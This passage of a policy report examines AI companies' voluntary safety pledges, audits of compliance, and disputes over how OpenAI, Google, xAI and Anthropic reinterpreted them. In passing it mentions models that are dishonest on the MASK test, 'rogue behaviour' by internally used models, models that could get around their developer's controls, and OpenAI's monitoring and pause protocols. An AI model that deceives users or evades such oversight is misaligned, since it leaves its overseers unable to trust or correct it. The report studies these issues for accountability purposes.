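The results on difficult targets may not transfer to pause pledges at all. A company that meets 80 percent of an ambitious emissions target has still prevented a good deal of pollution, and it can make up the rest later. But a company that trains a dangerous model without the required safeguards has broken its pause pledge entirely. The percentages from climate research don't show how often companies keep promises that can't be partly kept.

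## What did the shared pledges and principles say, and were they kept?

Since 2023, AI companies have signed several shared pledges at the invitation of governments. All the signatories accept much the same wording, so wording alone cannot explain why some kept their promises better than others. In the most detailed audit of a shared pledge, one company scored 83 percent and another 13 percent. The vaguer commitments in that pledge did not score clearly worse than the firmer ones. But the audit measured what companies published, which is an imperfect guide to what they did.

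### The White House commitments

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight commitments with the White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple in July 2024. *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (White House, 2023), which contains the text, opens with a preamble that is firmer than the commitments. Under the preamble, companies have a duty to test their systems, submit them to outside testing and make the results public, but under the sixth commitment they should report tests for dangerous capabilities only "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose".

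Where the commitments mention particular models, they cover only those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", a frontier that then included GPT-4 and Claude 2. CNAS (2023), a think tank in Washington, pointed out that this excluded every system no more capable than GPT-4. The promises about particular models therefore applied to no publicly available model on the day they were announced.

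The word "current" is ambiguous. If it refers to the frontier as of July 2023, the commitments would cover more models as the technology improved. If it refers to the frontier at the time of each release, they cover only a model that surpasses every other in the industry, and a company can avoid them by staying slightly behind. For the companies that signed in September, the White House changed the baseline to each company's own most advanced model. This removed the exemption for companies behind the frontier, but the commitments still didn't require any September signatory to test a new model weaker than its best one.

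The pledge also has an expiry condition. Companies "intend" the commitments to last until "regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force", but nobody is responsible for deciding when that has happened. The commitments outlasted President Biden's executive order on AI, which his successor rescinded. A company that wanted to drop the commitments could now argue that the rules in California or the European Union cover the same issues.

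The first commitment is to red-teaming, or deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. Companies promised to develop a testing regime for "all major public releases of new models within scope", and to give "significant attention" to listed risks such as biological weapons and models that copy themselves. The text sets no minimum depth for the tests and no consequence if a model does badly. The promise to publish reports on new models has no deadline, so a report can arrive well after the launch, as Google's did for one model in 2025.

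### What sixteen companies disclosed

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang and three colleagues audited all sixteen signatories. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the wording of the text, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. They then searched for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. They ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis so that each score would depend only on the company's own disclosures.

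The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77) and Microsoft (73). Apple came last with 13 percent, but it had signed only five months before the cutoff, while the others had signed at least fifteen months before it.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading developers, averaged 74 percent, while the other ten companies averaged 41 percent. The wording can hardly explain this gap. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments matched what the early signatories were already doing. If so, those companies' high scores partly reflect the shallow compliance that Downs and colleagues warned about in treaties.

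Wang and colleagues gave a company a zero on an indicator whenever they found no adequate document. A zero could therefore mean that the company had done nothing, that it had acted without saying so, or that the search had missed the evidence. The team accepts that most of the commitments did not require disclosure, but considers public evidence a fair standard for such prominent promises.

This matters most for the security of model weights, where the average score was 17 percent and eleven companies scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best, each meeting two of the three indicators. Only Anthropic documented a programme for detecting insider threats. A careful company might prefer not to describe how it monitors its staff, since that could help a thief. The researchers acknowledge this problem but note that each indicator had been met by at least one company, so some disclosure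 was evidently possible.

Some signatories also develop few or no models, so they have little to secure. Having no relevant models helped companies on the commitment to mark AI-generated content. Eight of the sixteen made no audio or image models and received full marks, which helped raise the average to 92 percent. The other eight averaged 84 percent. The highest and lowest scores in the audit are therefore both partly due to companies to which the commitment barely applied.

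The paper also scores Palantir, a data analysis company, inconsistently on weight security, giving it zero in the text but full marks in a chart. Full marks would raise the average for that commitment from 17 to 23 percent. The overall average of 53.3 percent appears to include those points, and would be 52.7 percent without them.

Two team members independently scored every item and agreed on 363 of 480, or 76 percent. Random yes-or-no answers would match about half the time, so this is only moderate agreement. The team settled the remaining cases by discussion and named ambiguous wording as a core source of the disagreement.

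Companies also read the commitments differently from the researchers. Meta believed it had kept the promise to share information because it had published material about its models' capabilities and limitations. The researchers gave no credit for this because they took "information sharing" to mean sharing something the public could not already see. Salesforce claimed credit for its bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws, but had not specified that the scheme covered its AI systems.

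The team was generous in other respects, giving credit for any constructive step even if the company also did something that had the opposite effect. For example, Meta's work with two child safety organisations earned it the point for protecting children, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse.

### Bug bounties and self-replication

Other reviewers looked at conduct as well as documents. A year after the first signing, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported that Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assesses AI companies for AI Lab Watch, thought most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments, but often weakly.

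Stein-Perlman's main example was bug bounties. Companies had promised to set up "bounty systems, contests, or prizes" for reporting weaknesses, or to add AI to their existing schemes. Google, Microsoft and Meta had bounties that excluded jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to ignore its safeguards. He said that even a scheme excluding many problems with models "arguably complies with the commitment".

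Transformer's reviewer said OpenAI's bounty excluded problems with its models altogether, so he counted it as a failure. Wang's team gave OpenAI full marks on the same commitment. OpenAI may have changed its scheme between the two reviews, or the reviewers may have read the commitment's wording differently.

The commitments were more useful to critics where they named a specific risk. The White House text mentions self-replication, so Stein-Perlman could point out that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test their models for it. Meta replied that it assessed its models for autonomous cyber capabilities, which could be a precursor to self-replication. But the companies had promised only to give the risk "significant attention" when designing their testing, so Meta could argue that it had complied.

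Companies could decide how thoroughly to test. The Washington Post reported that OpenAI compressed its testing of GPT-4o, a model it released in May 2024, into a single week. A whistleblower told the newspaper that staff had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. A week of tests still counts as red-teaming, so this was not clearly a breach.

### Did the vaguer commitments do worse?

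The audit's averages for each commitment allow a simple test. The table groups the eight commitments by how firmly they are worded. A commitment counts as firmer if it names something concrete that a company must do or produce, and as vaguer if it mainly names a cause to support or a direction to move in.

| Commitment | Operative and qualifying words | Wording | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
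| Red-teaming | "commit to internal and external red-teaming"; "major" releases "within scope" | Firmer | 35% |
| Weight security | "limiting access"; "appropriately secure environment" | Firmer | 17% |
| Outside reporting of flaws | "commit to establishing" bounties, contests or prizes "for systems within scope" | Firmer | 34% |
| Marking AI-generated content | "agree to develop robust mechanisms"; work with industry peers "as appropriate" | Firmer | 92% |
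| Public reporting | "commit to publish reports"; "significant" releases; "to the extent that these are responsible" | Firmer | 64% |
| Information sharing | "work toward"; "can facilitate"; "as appropriate" | Vaguer | 53% |
| Research on societal risks | "prioritize"; "commit generally to" | Vaguer | 55% |
| Society's greatest challenges | "agree to support"; "such as" | Vaguer | 35% |

Both groups average about 48 percent, so the vaguer commitments did no worse.

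With only eight items, that result is fragile. Another reader could reasonably group weight security with the vaguer commitments, because its heading is only a promise to "invest in" safeguards and nothing defines "appropriately secure". The firmer group would then score about 16 points higher than the vaguer one. If weight security stayed where it is and the inflated score for marking content were dropped, the vaguer group would instead score about 10 points higher. The data are too limited to show whether vague wording helps, harms or makes no difference.

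Comparisons within a single commitment are more informative because more of the wording stays the same. In the seventh commitment, companies "commit generally to" empowering their trust and safety teams and advancing AI safety research, among other things. Twelve of the sixteen companies received credit for research, but only two for empowering their teams. The two promises share a sentence and a verb but require different evidence. For the teams, the scorers wanted documents showing adequate resources or authority, which companies rarely publish.

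Under the sixth commitment, companies' reports should include safety evaluations, subject to the proviso about responsible disclosure, and the results of adversarial testing, which have no proviso of their own. About a third of companies earned credit for each, so the proviso made no visible difference.

More companies kept the firmly worded promise on information sharing than the hedged one, but the firm one was also easier to keep. All sixteen met the promise to "establish or join a forum" by belonging to the US AI Safety Institute's consortium. Only OpenAI and Anthropic scored for sharing information with governments, which companies had merely agreed to "work toward". Both had signed agreements giving the institute direct access to their models, a much more demanding step than joining a consortium.

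Vague wording could lower these scores by leading a company to do less, or raise them by making the pledge easier to satisfy, particularly when scorers give credit for any step in the right direction. The two effects could cancel out in the average score. Separating them would require knowing what each company did before and after it signed, and Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges require companies to report such changes.

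Companies' other reasons to publish seem to explain the scores better than the wording does. All sixteen companies reported their models' capabilities, which also helps to advertise the models. Almost none described an insider threat programme, even though the text is fairly specific about it, and describing one has no advertising value.

The researchers recommend precise wording that states a goal and what evidence would show that a company had met it. They had to invent such criteria themselves before they could score any company, which suggests that precise promises are easier to check. The scores do not show that companies keep precise promises more often.

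### The Seoul commitments and their deadline

The Seoul pledge of May 2024, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, had sixteen original signatories. It contains the strongest sentence in any of the shared pledges, which commits companies in extreme cases "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep its risks below set thresholds (text reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) calls this a strong pre-commitment that puts preventing emergencies ahead of commercial pressure.

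The strength of the pledge depends on the thresholds, but each company sets its own and judges whether its remaining risks are below them. The text adds that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". Many of the resulting frameworks don't meet that standard because their thresholds rely on undefined terms such as "meaningful uplift". Stelling and colleagues concluded that such vagueness makes it difficult to tell whether a company has kept its commitments.

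The phrase "as appropriate" appears four times. The commitment to assess risks before deploying a model is unqualified, but companies will assess them before and during training only "as appropriate". The phrase also softens the commitments to use outside evaluations, involve governments in setting thresholds, and share confidential details with trusted bodies.

Under the transparency commitment, companies will publish how they implement the rest of the pledge, except where this "would increase risk" or reveal commercially sensitive information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". Each company makes that judgment itself, and outsiders cannot check it without seeing what the company withheld. The final commitment requires companies to explain how, "if at all", outsiders help to assess their risks, so a company that involves no outsiders can comply by saying so.

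Under the Seoul pledge, companies may change their approach as the science develops, but they promised to publish the changes and their reasons. A company that deleted part of its approach without publishing the change would break the pledge even if its own framework allowed the deletion.

The easiest promise to check was to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025 (*Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus*, 2025). *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already had one in September 2024, which left thirteen signatories without one.

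At most ten of the original sixteen met the deadline, because the other six still had no full framework when METR compiled *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, months after the summit. Inflection, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi and the Chinese developer Zhipu had published no framework. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices without a framework for severe risks, and Samsung's framework covered only AI that runs on devices.

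Four more companies joined after the summit in Seoul, and the UK government added names to its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) on 7 February 2025, three days before the deadline. Of these later signatories, Magic and NVIDIA published frameworks, but the Chinese companies 01.AI and MiniMax did not. By late 2025, twelve of the twenty signatories had published frameworks.

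The signatories had also promised more than publishing a document. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, checked the frameworks against the text of the pledge shortly after the deadline. *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), a press release carried in the Journal of Cyber Policy, states that most signatories had failed to live up to every component, and names Meta, Mistral and xAI among them. Meta had published its framework that month, so the group evidently found fault with the contents as well as with missing documents.

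The pledge does not excuse signatories without frontier models from publishing a framework. Some of the companies that lack a framework might still argue that they had nothing to report, because the pledge defines frontier AI as models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", and a developer that has fallen behind may have none.

A date and a named document let outsiders identify exactly who was late, which was rarely possible with the White House commitments. The consequences of being late appear to have been slight. In July 2026, Mistral was one of four companies that did not answer a Future of Life Institute survey on safety practices, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Four months later it signed another international safety pledge, in Paris.

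### Feasibility in the OECD principles and the elections accord

Feasibility caveats also appear in documents with much wider support. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted its AI principles in 2019 and revised them in 2024. Governments endorse the principles, but companies do not sign them. The revised version asks developers and users of AI to explain in plain language what led to a system's output, "where feasible and useful". "Feasible" can be a sensible concession, since developers often cannot explain why a large model produced a particular answer. "Useful" gives companies a separate and easier reason not to explain, because they may consider an explanation useless even when they could write one.

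At the Munich Security Conference in February 2024, twenty technology companies signed an accord on deceptive AI content in that year's elections. Its eight commitments included "seeking to detect" such content on their platforms and "seeking to appropriately address" what they found. The second commitment required companies only to try, and each could decide for itself what was appropriate. A platform that looked for fake recordings of a candidate, found one and left it online could have kept both promises if it considered a label, or no action, appropriate. The companies also promised to tell the public how they were dealing with such content, but without common measures, outsiders could not readily compare their efforts. The accord also had a natural end date, since its title refers to elections in 2024.

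### Outside testing in the Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and other companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, alongside several governments. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) contains the full text. Developers commit to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also commit to support evaluation by "qualified independent evaluators", but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements".

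The first "appropriate" helps determine whether a test takes place, and the second lets the company influence how it is done. "Support" also does not oblige the company to commission a test or act on its findings. But the reference to existing practices probably weakens the promise most. A company can keep a promise to support outside testing in line with existing arrangements without changing anything, so the promise has almost no depth in Downs and colleagues' sense.

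Other parts of the declaration are firmer. Developers commit to build mechanisms for shutting down models "within their control, including during training and internal use", with no mention of feasibility. The signatories also commit to strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, under those authorities' oversight and with independent evaluation. This commitment has no "where appropriate", but it applies only where an authority has set or recognised a standard. The signatories also agree to publish the "non-sensitive" findings of their evaluations in a common format. This would reduce the silence that complicated the White House audit, although a company could still classify an embarrassing result as sensitive.

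The signatories use much weaker verbs for incident reporting. They "recognize the value of" strengthening existing arrangements and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

More specific language on outside testing was available two months before the Paris Call was signed. In September, after several chief executives had called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, more than 100 researchers and organisation leaders signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Under its terms, a company cannot own or govern its evaluators, have other significant business with them, or make their pay depend on their findings. The evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose what access they had. Each of these conditions would give outsiders something to check, whereas the Paris Call does not define "independent". Its drafters had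 a model for a firmer clause, so a lack of ideas does not explain the wording.

The weaker wording may have helped to attract signatories, but Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The declaration contains no shared limits on risk, and the French group CeSIA objected that it was too weak.

The list of signatories took time to settle. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) named six countries and ten companies in a list that was still open. The Dutch copy, a day later, named nine countries and nine companies, without the Japanese developer Sakana AI. The wording also differs slightly, since the Dutch copy and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) include "verification" among the areas that need urgent results, but the Canadian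 copy does not. This difference is in the introduction, so it does not change any company's duties.

The Paris Call was less than a month old in early December 2026, too recent to judge whether the companies had kept it. It will also be harder to judge than the Seoul pledge, because it has no deadline.

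## How have AI companies reinterpreted what they promised?

AI companies accused of breaking a safety promise have often replied that the promise covered less than their critics thought. OpenAI, Google and xAI have each given a version of this answer since 2024. They argued about which team, model or situation the promise covered, rather than relying on "where feasible" or "as appropriate". Some of the decisive words did not look like qualifying clauses.

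### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team, led by co-founder Ilya Sutskever and researcher Jan Leike. The team had four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI said it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". "Compute" means computing power, which AI researchers need for any large experiment.

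The phrase "secured to date" limits the commitment's scope by excluding any computing power OpenAI obtained after July 2023. This limit was easy to miss. That same month, Shapira wrote in *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead* that the team would get 20 percent of the company's computing resources, without mentioning a cutoff.

The pledge also lacked a schedule. Quartz cites a person who said OpenAI never made clear whether it meant "20% each year for four years" or "5% a year for four years". Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in the first year and doubled its total every year. Over four years, the team would receive 20 units if it got 5 a year, 80 if it got 20 a year, and 300 if, as Shapira's wording implies, it got a fifth of the company's total each year.

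In May 2024, Fortune (2024) cited half a dozen people familiar with the team's work who said OpenAI had never allocated the promised computing power. The team received far less, through an ordinary budget that OpenAI reassessed every quarter. According to Quartz, leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more chips. By then, Sutskever and Leike had resigned, and OpenAI had dissolved the team and was folding its work into broader research (Goldman, 2024).

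On the narrowest reading, OpenAI had not yet broken the pledge, because the four years run until July 2027 and the pledge set no minimum for the first ten months. But the team that was to receive the rest no longer existed. That summer, OpenAI wrote to US senators that the commitment had always been to safety work across the company, not to a single team, and that it continued to uphold it. Altman made the same claim in a post.

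This reading fits poorly with the announcement, in which "this effort" directly follows the description of the new team. It also makes the pledge much harder to check. Members of a team know roughly how many chips they have, and some of them talked to reporters. Nobody outside OpenAI's management can add up how much computing power the whole company uses for "safety", or say what counts toward the total.

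### What counts as a new or frontier model?

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, the report in which it normally describes a model's safety tests. OpenAI's reason was that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. The day after the release, OpenAI announced its current framework and promised to continue publishing its findings "with each frontier model release".

OpenAI did not define "frontier" in that announcement, but its list of earlier releases with published findings included o3-mini, a small and cheap model, and Operator, a web-browsing agent. Someone reading that list would reasonably have expected a report on GPT-4.1 too. The framework doesn't settle whether GPT-4.1 needed one, since it gives o1 and o3 as examples of frontier models and requires public reports only for "major deployments". The Seoul pledge similarly covers only models that match or exceed the most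 advanced ones. OpenAI's position was therefore arguable, and the release did not breach the promise, which OpenAI made a day later.

Google's framework commits the company to re-evaluate a model when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini 3 reasons for longer before answering. The new version scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations, and Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports the exchange.

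A Google spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. After a follow-up question, the spokesperson added that Google had done more safety evaluations and that these supported the launch. A week later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro and published a separate model card for it. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model, and that people had used an unannounced frontier model for seven days.

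The inference is plausible, but it rests on timing. The two scores also compare Deep Think with the standard model rather than with the previous Deep Think, so they probably overstate what the update added. Google's first answer is weak because the wording Gallagher quotes requires new evaluations after a large enough improvement in performance, even if the underlying model has not changed. Google's second answer is better because promising to evaluate a model does not commit the company to publishing the results. It may have kept its word if it ran the extra tests in time.

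xAI's commitment contained a number, which should have left less to argue about. Its August 2025 framework ruled out deploying a model that was dishonest at least half the time on the MASK test. According to Gallagher, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 a week later with a score of 71.9 percent. The company's explanation was that it had designed the model for coding, so the threshold did not apply. Gallagher objects that a dishonest model is, if anything, more dangerous when it acts on its own, as coding models do.

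Gallagher lists this case under "ignoring the rules", which seems fair because the threshold was clear and she mentions no exception for coding models. After the model failed, xAI kept the threshold but narrowed the set of models it applied to. It later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49 percent, just under the limit.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and the condition about autonomy

The best-documented dispute concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software that OpenAI released on 5 February 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that Altman called it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity". OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) is more cautious, stating that OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High level but treated it as High because it could not rule that out. The model had passed the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests. In one, a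 set of simulated attacks on computer networks, it completed 80 percent of the scenarios, compared with 53 percent for its predecessor.

OpenAI's framework lists the consequences of a High rating in one row of a table. The argument depends on how that row's columns relate to each other.

| Column | What the framework has for High cybersecurity capability |
|---|---|
| Capability threshold | The model can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate finding and exploiting important software flaws |
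| Associated risk | Far more cyberattacks. Also, "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", a model able to get around OpenAI's own controls could undermine the company's handling of every other risk |
| Safeguards | Security controls; safeguards against misuse "for external deployment"; safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment"; work on cyberdefence |

Misalignment means a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. The disputed safeguards protect OpenAI against its own model while staff use it internally, so the public launch was not what triggered them.

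OpenAI had not put the full misalignment safeguards in place. It had monitored its staff's use of Codex models for five months, but only after the fact. The system card acknowledges that this monitoring would not be adequate for the kind of safeguards report needed for internal deployment risks.

In a note in the same document, OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous. Readers could think that every model with High cyber capability needed the safeguards before large-scale internal use, but OpenAI had meant to require them only for models that also had long-range autonomy. It had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had such autonomy, so by its own reading the framework required nothing more.

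The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken its framework and therefore a California law that requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) covers both the allegation and OpenAI's response. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote of the supposedly ambiguous language that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". Gallagher reports that Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, also found the language clear.

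### Which reading fits the framework better?

OpenAI's reading has more support in the framework than its critics acknowledge. The safeguards column is headed "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", which suggests that each safeguard addresses a risk in the column beside it. Misalignment safeguards address the risk of a model escaping OpenAI's controls, and the framework mentions that risk only in combination with autonomy. Elsewhere, OpenAI says it chooses safeguards by first identifying the plausible ways a harm could come about in a given deployment. If a model can't act alone for long, there may be no plausible way for misalignment to cause harm.

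The layout supports the critics' reading. OpenAI put conditions on individual safeguards, such as "for external deployment", in the safeguards column. It could have listed autonomy there too if it wanted that to be a condition, but it did not.

The critics have a stronger argument in an appendix, which lists several claims OpenAI can use to show that its misalignment safeguards are good enough. One is "Lack of Autonomous Capability", which OpenAI could claim if its tests showed that the model cannot act autonomously in the way the company fears. This claim would be nearly useless on OpenAI's reading of the table, because only autonomous models would need the safeguards.

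If the appendix is taken seriously, both sides agree that autonomy matters but disagree about who bears the burden of proof. Critics read a High rating as creating a duty that OpenAI can end by showing that the model lacks autonomy, while OpenAI thinks the duty begins only once somebody shows that the model has autonomy.

This difference was decisive in February because OpenAI could not have shown with much confidence whether its model was capable of long-range autonomy. The company said it had no robust tests for this and relied on proxies such as TerminalBench, which tests work at a computer's command line. A spokesperson told Nolan that the proxies and the judgement of internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, indicated no such capability. That may well be right, but it is weaker evidence than the demonstration the appendix describes.

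OpenAI handled two uncertainties about the model in opposite ways. It could not rule out High cyber capability, so it assumed the model had it, which triggered safeguards against customers who might misuse the model. It could not rule out autonomy with robust tests either, but it assumed the model lacked it, which spared the company a requirement on its own staff's work.

The system card contains mixed evidence on whether the model could run a serious attack alone. In simulated network attacks, OpenAI saw signs of "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model was still making progress on hard cybersecurity problems after tens of hours. But the model solved none of the attacks set by Irregular, an outside security laboratory, which required planning over many stages. It also failed OpenAI's hardest scenarios on evading defences.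 These results are reasonable grounds for doubting that the model could run such an attack, but it would be harder to justify calling the question closed.

On balance, the critics' reading of the requirement is better, though OpenAI's account of the requirement's purpose is coherent. OpenAI drafted the framework, found the ambiguity and resolved it in its own favour. Courts often do the opposite with contracts, resolving an ambiguous term against the party that drafted it, because that party could have written it more clearly.

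OpenAI disclosed its interpretation publicly, in the launch document. Without that note, the Midas Project would have found it much harder to work out what had happened. But OpenAI could have amended the framework before the release. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, pointed out that even the California law lets a company change its plan as needed, so long as it follows the plan it has. The Midas Project argued that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the launch.

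### After the launch

OpenAI told Nolan it was confident that it had complied with the law. The California attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. OpenAI promised in its note to make the intended meaning explicit in a future version of the framework, but seven months later it was still linking to the April 2025 text. On 28 September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was working on a framework to codify its newer practices.

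*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes what OpenAI had learned in the meantime from limited internal use of a model trained to work alone for long periods. Staff saw new kinds of failure that pre-deployment tests had missed, and OpenAI paused access. The episode shows why a company might want safeguards in place before its tests find a problem, though it involved a different model and so doesn't show that GPT-5.3-Codex was dangerous.

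By August OpenAI had also replaced the kind of monitoring it had called inadequate in February. Under the new system, OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after concerning activity is discovered. If the system reports a likely violation of a critical security boundary and staff cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the activity it monitors. The company made the change after a security incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, not because anyone had settled what the framework required.

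In July, after rogue behaviour by models that OpenAI was using internally, Calvin and Johnston both told Fortune (2026) that, as they read the framework, a model had apparently reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, which would trigger the halt clause. That threshold depends on terms such as "novel strategies" and "hardened targets", which leave much room for argument. OpenAI later named Astra as the first model it had designated Critical and said the evidence about Astra was separate from the Hugging Face incident, so it apparently never gave the earlier model that rating.

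### Could a reader have seen these disputes coming?

| Case | Words at issue | What the company relied on | Foreseeable from the wording? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment team | "this effort" | A wider reading of who would benefit | Arguments about the amount and schedule, yes; a change of recipient, no |
| GPT-4.1 | "frontier model" | A scope limit with no definition | Yes |
| Deep Think | "material increase in performance" | A vague standard, and the claim that the model was not new | Yes |
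| Grok Code Fast 1 | Dishonest less than half the time on MASK | An exception for coding models | No |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | "in conjunction with" | A condition placed beside the risk instead of the safeguard | Yes, with close reading |

Soon after the framework came out, readers remarked that OpenAI's table left it unclear whether autonomy was the trigger for the misalignment safeguards. This counts a little in OpenAI's favour, since it is hard to argue that the wording was plain when careful readers with no stake in the launch found it confusing. But it also means OpenAI had most of a year to fix the wording before the dispute.

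In these cases, the companies mostly reinterpreted what their commitments covered. Even xAI's numerical standard, the most precise of the five, failed because the company disputed which models it covered. It helps to check a new commitment for undefined nouns as well as hedging verbs. For example, "each frontier model release" contains no "may" or "where feasible", but it lets the company decide which releases need a report.

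Feasibility caveats and discretionary wording do not appear in the table, but they may still be harmful. Public disputes arise over promises firm enough to support an accusation that a company broke them, so a list of disputes, like a count of breaches, makes firmer promises look more troublesome.

Companies can also avoid an obligation by judging that a model falls short of the threshold, which requires no argument over wording. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, as saying that the policy created an "enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities." Karnofsky does not believe that Anthropic made unreasonable decisions under that pressure. But a generous rating is much harder for outsiders to detect than a disputed reading of a clause. In the GPT-5.3-Codex case, both wording and judgment mattered, because OpenAI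 read the table as making autonomy decisive and then judged autonomy with tests it did not consider robust.

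## Which commitments were withdrawn or rewritten, and how openly?

AI companies have given up some of their firmest safety promises by rewriting them. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause and explained why at length. In January 2024, OpenAI removed a ban on military use in an update it described as making its rules clearer. Rewriting a promise does not breach it, and outsiders may not notice the change unless the company announces it.

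### Anthropic's pause pledge

In September 2023, Anthropic became the first AI company to publish a safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could build larger models but could not yet follow the safety procedures they required. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (May 2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

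The safety procedures came in numbered sets called AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-2 applied to the models of the time, and ASL-3 to models that might help people with modest resources make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in its announcement of version 3.0 that it had deliberately left ASL-4 and above largely undefined.

Anthropic's pledge not to proceed without the required safeguards had no feasibility caveat or discretionary wording, but it did have a vague standard ("acceptable" risk), an exception for extreme emergencies and a procedure for the board to amend it. The pledge also ruled out little for the most dangerous models, because Anthropic had not written most of the safeguard requirements for them.

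The company recalled in 2026 that it had expected some later safeguards, such as protection against misuse by states, to be difficult or impossible for one company to achieve. It had hoped that governments would be coordinating such safeguards by then. But its promise to pause, as written, did not depend on governments doing so.

### What version 3.0 put in its place

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. It centres on a table with columns for capability thresholds, Anthropic's own plans for each, and its recommendations for the whole industry.

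Anthropic's recommendations for the industry and its own plans differ most for AI that can automate or dramatically speed up research. Under the recommendations, a developer should make a strong argument that no user, even one backed by a leading state, becomes significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing its weights. The argument should cover malicious insiders, including the chief executive, and the possibility that the model itself has dangerous goals. For the same threshold, Anthropic itself plans to run ambitious security projects, log all critical development activity and use AI to search the logs, test its models' alignment systematically, and publish its findings for outside review. It could do all of this and still be unable to make the argument it recommends. Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

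The 2023 pledge required Anthropic to pause if it lacked the necessary safeguards. Version 3.0 instead requires it to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining whether it has crossed a threshold, whether it believes it meets the recommended standard, and whether the benefits of its models justify the remaining risk. Only the promises about competitors in Appendix A still require a delay.

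Anthropic sets out its more specific plans in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals are "not hard commitments but rather public goals". It may change them, though it will "strive to avoid" lowering a goal just because it cannot reach it. Early results suggest that a non-binding goal can still lead to action. In February, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal system that could find ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all its bug bounty participants combined. It had "moderate confidence" of succeeding by January 2027. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records the goal as complete on 6 October. Anthropic made this judgment itself, by comparing the system with bounties it had run between April and September.

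The policy still contains some firm promises. Anthropic "will maintain or improve on" its ASL-3 protections against the simpler weapons threats, will not use contracts to stop employees from raising safety concerns, and will commission an outside review of its compliance about once a year. But the reviewers will check whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not whether the results were safe.

### Were Anthropic's reasons good ones?

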